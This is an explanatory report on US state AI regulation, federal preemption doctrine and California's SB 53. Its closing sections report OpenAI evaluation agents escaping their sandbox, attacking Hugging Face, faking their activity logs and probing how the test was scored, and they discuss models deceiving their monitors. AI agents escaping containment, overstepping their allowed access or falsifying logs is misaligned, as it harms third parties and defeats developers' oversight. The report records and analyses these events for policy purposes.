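# State AI Laws, Federal Preemption and Jurisdiction Shopping by AI Developers

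## How states and Washington share power over AI

In the United States, both the states and the federal government make law about artificial intelligence. Congress has enacted no general AI statute, and the states have filled much of the gap, with more than 200 laws by the spring of 2026 according to *AI Law Center* (2026), a tracker run by the law firm Orrick. California, New York and Illinois now regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. The White House, the Justice Department and some members of Congress want to block or override many of the state laws, arguing that a patchwork of differing rules holds American companies back. In 2025 a proposed moratorium, which would have banned state and local AI regulation for ten years, reached the Senate, which struck it from a budget bill on July 1 (Hung, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, 2026).

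AI developers can respond to state law by suing, lobbying for a federal statute, or jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing where to locate, incorporate, build, sell or sue to get more favourable rules. How well these strategies work depends on constitutional law that courts developed long before AI, mostly in disputes over goods such as meat, fruit and cars.

### Where state power comes from, and how federal law displaces it

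The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, while states have a general power, which courts call the police power, to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their people. A state legislature can therefore require safety tests for chatbots without federal permission, as long as the law stays within constitutional limits. One limit is the First Amendment, which Elon Musk's company xAI has invoked against state AI laws. The limits that matter most for the division of power are preemption and the dormant Commerce Clause.

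Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sorts the Supreme Court's preemption cases into a few kinds.

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that federal law displaces state law. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court used that clause to strike down California slaughterhouse rules even though meatpackers could have obeyed both the state and federal rules.

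In field preemption, courts infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate because federal regulation is so pervasive or the federal interest so dominant. Arizona, for example, could not make it a state crime to violate a federal requirement to carry immigration papers, even though the state rule matched the federal one.

Conflict preemption covers state laws that clash with federal law, and it comes in two forms. Impossibility preemption applies where nobody could obey both laws. For example, if federal law banned avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state banned those with less than 8 percent, no seller could comply with both. Obstacle preemption applies where a state law interferes with what Congress was trying to do, as when Massachusetts penalised companies trading with Burma more harshly than the federal sanctions did.

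Without a federal AI statute, most preemption doctrines have little to apply to. There is no express preemption clause to cite, and lawyers at the firm Benesch note that federal AI regulation does not yet "occupy the field". They expect challengers to rely on conflict preemption against particular laws. But Justice Thomas rejects one form of it, obstacle preemption, because it lets judges strike down state laws for clashing with purposes that Congress never enacted, and Justice Gorsuch has joined his call to abandon it. Theirs is still a minority view, but the Court as a whole has warned against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into whether a state law is in tension with federal aims, and it sometimes presumes that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers.

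If Congress does legislate, much will depend on small choices of wording. As Adkins and colleagues explain, a ban on state laws "related to" a subject blocks more of them than a ban that applies only when a federal rule is "covering" the subject. The word "requirements" normally includes duties that courts enforce through lawsuits, such as the duty not to be negligent. A ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not include those duties, so people injured by boats could still sue.

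Congress can also add a savings clause, which lists the state laws that a preempting law leaves in force. These clauses protect less than they seem to. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff argued that Honda was negligent for building a car without a driver's airbag. The federal vehicle safety act had a savings clause for common-law liability, and the Court agreed that this clause kept the act's express preemption provision from barring the suit. But it still held the suit preempted, as an obstacle to a federal policy of letting carmakers choose among safety devices.

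States kept more power over nuclear energy, which is the closer parallel for a technology that people fear. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court let California block new reactors until the state was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the state's reasons were economic. The Court also upheld punitive damages for Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker contaminated with plutonium, finding it "difficult to believe" that Congress would remove every remedy for injured people without saying so. In a later case about natural gas, it allowed state antitrust claims because antitrust law applies to every business and is not aimed at gas companies. These decisions suggest that generally applicable state laws, such as consumer protection, nuisance and negligence law, are more likely to survive a federal AI statute than state laws written for AI developers.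 Congress could still displace both if it said so clearly.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers is a floor because it allows state laws that protect consumers better. The airbag policy in *Geier* worked as a ceiling. A federal rule that gives companies a choice is not always a ceiling, however. In a later case over rear seatbelts, the Court let the state suit go ahead because giving companies a choice of belt had not been a significant federal objective.

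The same federal requirement can either allow or block stricter state rules, depending on whether it is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious AI accidents. Illinois could still require outside audits if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A moratorium goes further because it bars state rules without necessarily replacing them with federal ones.

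Those who favour broad preemption point to the cost of complying with many regimes and to the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment, that local lawmakers are easier to hold to account, and that injury lawsuits address harms regulators failed to foresee. The technology industry presses the cost argument, and CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology and communications firms, wants a "consistent national approach". The cost argument supports a single rule but doesn't settle how strict it should be, since a strict federal ceiling would give companies as much uniformity as a lax one.

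### Why an executive order is not enough

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can tell the Justice Department to sue a state or tell an agency to start writing a rule, but it cannot by itself cancel a state law. Only federal law can do that, and an order that rests on no statute isn't federal law. A statute can displace state law, and so can an agency rule if Congress gave the agency power to make it. The airbag policy in *Geier*, for example, came from the Department of Transportation, acting under the vehicle safety act. The President's own decisions can also displace state law when a statute authorises them. In the Burma case, Congress had authorised the President to add or waive sanctions, and the Massachusetts law fell partly because it undercut that discretion.

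President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws has no such statute behind it. Lawyers who usually represent different sides reached similar conclusions about its legal force. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order*, concluded that the draft did not itself preempt or invalidate any state law. The corporate law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) that the agency initiatives in the final order were unlikely to have a legal basis for broad preemption, and advised them to keep complying with state law.

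### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read this grant as also limiting state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or unduly burden it, even when Congress has not legislated. This unwritten limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

Discrimination is easier to prove. A state that lets its own wineries ship to customers but bars out-of-state wineries from doing so will almost certainly lose in court, and so would a state that exempted only in-state AI companies from its safety rules.

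Courts use a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) for laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that they would carry Arizona's name. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Court held that an even-handed law falls only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona's order failed that test, but plaintiffs don't often win this way.

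Businesses also used to argue that a state may not regulate conduct beyond its borders. Older decisions on milk, beer and liquor prices contained language supporting this view, which would have been a strong argument against state AI laws because most AI models come from outside any given state. The Supreme Court greatly weakened the argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement. Californians eat a lot of pork but raise almost none, so the cost of new barns fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state producers, but asked for a nearly automatic rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce in other states. No justice accepted that rule, and the Court read the old price cases as decisions against protectionism.

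The justices divided over the *Pike* balancing test. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges cannot weigh animal welfare against dollars. Sotomayor and Kagan would keep the test but found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Chief Justice Roberts and three others thought the producers had alleged one and, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the opinion, wanted the lower court to reconsider. California won five to four, but six justices kept the balancing test. Denning (2023) summarises the result in the subtitle of *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*: "Extraterritoriality Is Dead, Long Live the Dormant Commerce ...".

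The pork law applied to sales in California. The Court did not approve state laws that directly govern dealings with no connection to the state, and it is hard to tell which dealings those are when the service is online. Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, argue that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. A chatbot operator that can do so can show a warning only to users in California. Training is harder to separate by state, because a developer trains one model and offers it everywhere. Any Commerce Clause challenge to the laws on the most capable models would have to address that difficulty.

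### Jurisdictional hooks and the ways around them

Every state law needs a jurisdictional hook, the fact that brings a company under the law. The hook largely determines which kind of jurisdiction shopping will work.

| Hook | What a state can reach with it | How a company can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a product to people in the state | Warnings, safety duties, disclosures | Withdraw the product there, or geoblock it (switch it off for users in that place) |
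| Offices and staff in the state | Employment and whistleblower law | Move the staff |
| Data centres in the state | Electricity, water and land use | Build elsewhere |
| A corporate charter from the state | Directors' duties and corporate form | Reincorporate in another state |
| A state licence | Lending, insurance and similar trades | Seek a federal licence, or one from a friendlier state |
| Injury to someone in the state | Negligence, nuisance and consumer suits | Steer the dispute to another court or into arbitration |

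A company that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin must still follow a California law that applies to sales in the state. To escape the law, it would also have to give up its California customers, and few companies can afford to lose that revenue. A law that depends on the location of an office or a data centre is much easier to escape. Companies can also shop for courts by filing suit where they expect sympathetic judges.

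### What counts as a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training uses these operations to adjust a model's internal numbers and improve its predictions.

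A developer can estimate the total operations in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's operations per second and by the length of the run in seconds. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, while 20,000 such chips would need 58 days.

Legislators like thresholds based on training compute because a developer knows the figure before the model exists, and because small companies can't reach the threshold by accident. But compute only indirectly measures what a model can do. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently.

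### A map of state AI law in 2026

The latest full count comes from Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. By July 1, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws that year, against 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The total for all of 2025 was 159. California had not yet passed its bills for the year, and it has since enacted several on chatbots and on digital replicas of real people, according to CCIA. (Regional AI rules exist outside the United States too, for instance in Shenzhen and Shanghai.)

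Trackers define "AI law" differently. For 2025, MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 laws, while *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) counts roughly 100. The totals also overstate how many laws affect AI companies. Only 28 of MultiState's 144 impose mandates on the private sector, and most of those apply to a single industry or use.

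The largest group that year was the 67 laws restricting deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio of people. Congress has also passed a law in this area, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent.

Chatbots were the busiest subject of state AI legislation in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states by late August and covered about 126 bills in 37 states by November. Most of the laws require operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human, but the details vary. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington State require a reminder every three hours, and every hour for minors. Idaho and Nebraska require one every three hours for minors. An operator can satisfy all five states by following the strictest rules, so these differences burden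 operators less than the number of laws suggests. Rules on age checks and parental control, on which Republican and Democratic legislators disagree, will be harder to reconcile.

States have pulled back from broad rules on automated decisions, in which software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical coverage. Colorado's legislature heavily cut down its 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, and Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of such protection across the country. States are still passing narrower laws, including at least six in 2026 on health insurers' use of AI. An Illinois amendment on AI in employment took effect in January of that year.

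Laws on frontier developers are the rarest kind of state AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies them in only three states, California, New York and Illinois. These laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. Connecticut adopted only one part of this approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

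Texas chose a lighter approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, in force since January 2026. The act forbids building or deploying AI with the intent to incite self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully, and it requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem. Unlike the frontier laws, it does not require safety frameworks. It also overrides city and county ordinances on the use of AI, much as the federal preemption that many states are resisting would override state laws.

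## California's frontier AI law, SB 53

California was the first state to enact a law written for frontier developers. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. It would also have placed duties on the companies that supply computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. Developers would have needed the ability to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

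Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 sorted models by size and cost. Small, specialised models can be dangerous and large ones can do trivial work, so he thought a law aimed only at large models might give the public a "false sense of security". Some in the industry had also warned that developers would leave the state, and the governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

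Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener wrote SB 53 to put their recommendations into law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that as the bill moved through the legislature, lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

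Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law also selects developers by size, so his earlier objection can't fully explain why he changed his mind. The main difference is that SB 53 requires far less of the developers it covers.

### Who the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full statute, which sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations in training. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started training, such a model using that much computing power itself. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

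Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory inside a big technology company qualifies as a large frontier developer on its parent's revenue. Money from investors doesn't count, so a start-up that has raised $5 billion and sells almost nothing is a frontier developer if it trains a big enough model, but not a large frontier developer.

These definitions do not mention California or require a developer to have an office, a customer, a data centre or a corporate charter there. The closest thing in the text to a basis for jurisdiction is a whistleblower provision that lets an employee seek a court order in a county where the violation occurred, or where the developer resides or does business.

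The required connection to California therefore has to come from general law. A court can hear a case only if the defendant has some connection to the state, and California courts presume that the legislature does not intend its statutes to govern conduct elsewhere. These limits don't help OpenAI or Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco, but they could help a developer in another state or country. If that developer sold to Californians, the state could cite the Supreme Court's pork decision, though the pork law applied to sales in California and most of SB 53's duties begin with training. If the developer refused Californian customers, it would still fit the statute's definitions, but the state would have a much weaker case for enforcing the law against it.

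### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 is concerned with very large disasters. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
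- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The harm must also arise from a "single incident," so a chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time, in separate conversations, would not meet the definition.

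### What developers owe the state and the public

The law's central duty applies only to large frontier developers, each of which must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy of the model). The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification.

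Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Giving a model to outside testers for evaluation does not count as a release.

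Developers also use models internally, sometimes for months before releasing them. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another "reasonable" schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

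All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
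- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Fortune (2026) summarised SB 53's reporting duty as covering incidents that lead to "injuries or damages", but the law is narrower. Property damage alone from stolen weights or a loss of control counts only if it amounts to a catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt, and the company had no duty to report it.

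The whistleblower provisions are stronger than the rest of the act. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of the act or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. In court, an employee has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. Other employees get none of these new protections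 and have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer faces them if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but face no fines under it for violating them. The attorney general might still be able to sue them under California's general unfair competition law.

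SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and developers could then comply with that rule instead, even if it did not require reports to California. The act also overrides any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

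### One developer's year

A hypothetical company had $800 million in revenue in 2026. By early 2027, it has used 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's original training run and 3 × 10^25 on later training, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. This makes it a large frontier developer, and its 2027 might look like this.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| January | It is already a large frontier developer | A published framework, with a review at least once in the year |
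| End of March, June, September and December | Staff use the model internally | Four confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments |
| June 10 | It releases the model | A transparency report with risk summaries, by the same day |
| August 3 | It discovers that the model has deceived its monitors in ordinary use, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | An incident report by August 18 |
| September 1 | It loosens its framework | The new version and a justification by October 1 |
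| November 15 | It releases a substantially modified version | A second transparency report |

It must also notify the covered employees of their rights. If it skipped one of the quarterly summaries, the fine could reach $1 million, which is 0.125 percent of its revenue. If its revenue were $400 million, it would still have to provide the two transparency reports in their basic form, the incident report and the employee notices, but not the framework or the internal-use summaries.

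The paperwork is light for a company of this size, and a careful developer would write much of it anyway. The company must also follow its framework, and the cost of doing so is harder to predict because it depends on what the company promised.

### The first year

The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law in December 2025. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also meant to satisfy the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

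Having two frameworks has caused OpenAI trouble with the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. The group made its first allegation before the second framework existed. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level and was being cautious. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, in models with high cyber risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

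OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had only proxies for this ability, not a definitive test. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

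The watchdog's September allegations are simpler. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI is to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the July break-in had made most pressing.

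The September case looks stronger than the February one. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the act. If OpenAI's newer framework is that framework, it is doubtful that testing models under a different one is enough, although OpenAI says the newer one "explains how" its existing practices meet legal requirements, which makes it sound like a guide to other documents. What OpenAI promised is still open to argument. It may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be over whether its system cards properly summarised the risk assessments. The act's good-faith exception wouldn't settle the matter, because it covers misleading statements and not failures to follow a framework.

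*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report and the most detailed study of the law's implementation, is more favourable. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have built on it. But ten months after the law took effect, the report still treats basic questions as open, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluators and more information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in how these questions are settled.

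### Models below the threshold

To determine whether a model is a frontier model, SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model is not a frontier model. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it after release, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the improved model is a frontier model.

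Even with this inclusive method of counting, some of the strongest models may fall below the threshold. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If his figures count operations as the statute does, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are.

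That doesn't necessarily free Anthropic from the act. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the compute threshold. But most of the duties, including the framework and transparency reports, apply only to the developer's frontier models. The act encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving other models. A developer could therefore release its most capable model without a transparency report if training it took less compute than the threshold. The whistleblower chapter, however, covers risks from any foundation model, a broader class of general-purpose models, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

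Other developers may fall outside the act altogether:

- A company that has never used more than 10^26 operations on one model has no duties, whatever its revenue and whatever its models can do.
- A company that adapts someone else's frontier model is probably exempt, because a frontier developer must itself have used the required computing power.
- A developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one may need to count only the small model's training. The act does not mention the operations spent on producing the data.

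The first of these gaps will grow as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, about a ninth of the threshold.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions so that they still fit models at the frontier. The department has to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can check, which favours compute and revenue over measures of capability. The legislature would have to pass any change.

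### Disclosure without a minimum standard

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to do what it described. The act sets no maximum level of risk and doesn't forbid a developer to release a dangerous model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarised the obligation as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer must also explain its approach to using outside assessors, but the act doesn't require it to hire any.

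Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten principles for governing frontier AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

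The design may also discourage ambitious promises. A company that commits to four risk categories with three tiers each has many more ways to break the law than one that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Companies can also weaken an inconvenient commitment if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project wrote that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model.

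Defenders of the law answer that nobody yet knows what the minimum standard should be. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present its transparency rules as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Ziosi and colleagues, whose lead writer was also Singer, argue further that writing rules too early can entrench bad practice, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. They conclude that the state should first make the companies, which hold most of the expertise, show what they do and why.

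This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but it holds only if the evidence becomes available. The Office of Emergency Services need not publish its first report until January 2027, and that report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The most informative safety incident of the law's first year fell outside its reporting rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The Midas Project's allegations, however, show the law working roughly as intended, since OpenAI published commitments and outsiders compared them with its conduct.

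OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, such as a model getting past a third party's security to reach confidential information. SB 53 already covers part of this, since a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training and must assess the risks of internal use. But the law does not require developers to report a break-in that injures no one.

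### What California added in 2026

The legislature's main response to the criticism about verification was SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. An earlier version would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission and directed the state to write minimum standards. Amendments on August 24 removed both provisions, which the software industry's trade association, BSA, welcomed. The Senate passed the amended bill 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027.

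The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. These auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one, but they have some reason to, because an audit that met the state's standards would be relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though it would not decide the case.

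Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while BSA worried that California would create a separate regime before national and international standards were settled. McNerney's office called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

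California imposed firmer duties in other laws that year. One new law requires companies that sell synthetic genes to verify their customers and check what genetic material they ship, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It addresses biological weapons, one of the dangers in SB 53's definition, by regulating the suppliers of the material. SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots, requires operators to undergo independent safety audits and allows an injured child or a parent to sue. SB 53 requires no such audits of frontier developers and gives people injured by a frontier model no right to sue.

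## California's lawsuit over the OpenAI agent attacks

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. SB 53 had not even required OpenAI to report the attack. Bonta sued under two older laws that apply to every business in the state, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisances.

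### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. The agents escaped this environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them had found a message board where agents left each other notes, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Pho (2026) in Mission Local's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

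Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, whereas early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

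METR's investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI knew beforehand, which is a central issue in the lawsuit.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

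Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The July attack involved conduct covered by the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. But it injured nobody, and the damage was far below the act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

The fourth kind, deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, is harder to rule out. It requires no injury, and the July agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes only deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so the state could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation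 OpenAI was running. The state would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act does not explain.

The Office of Emergency Services read the law differently. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

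The gap dates from the bill's last weeks in the legislature. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments had limited some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm" to address opponents' concerns. Other amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's bill at the time also covered events that showed an increased risk before anyone was hurt.

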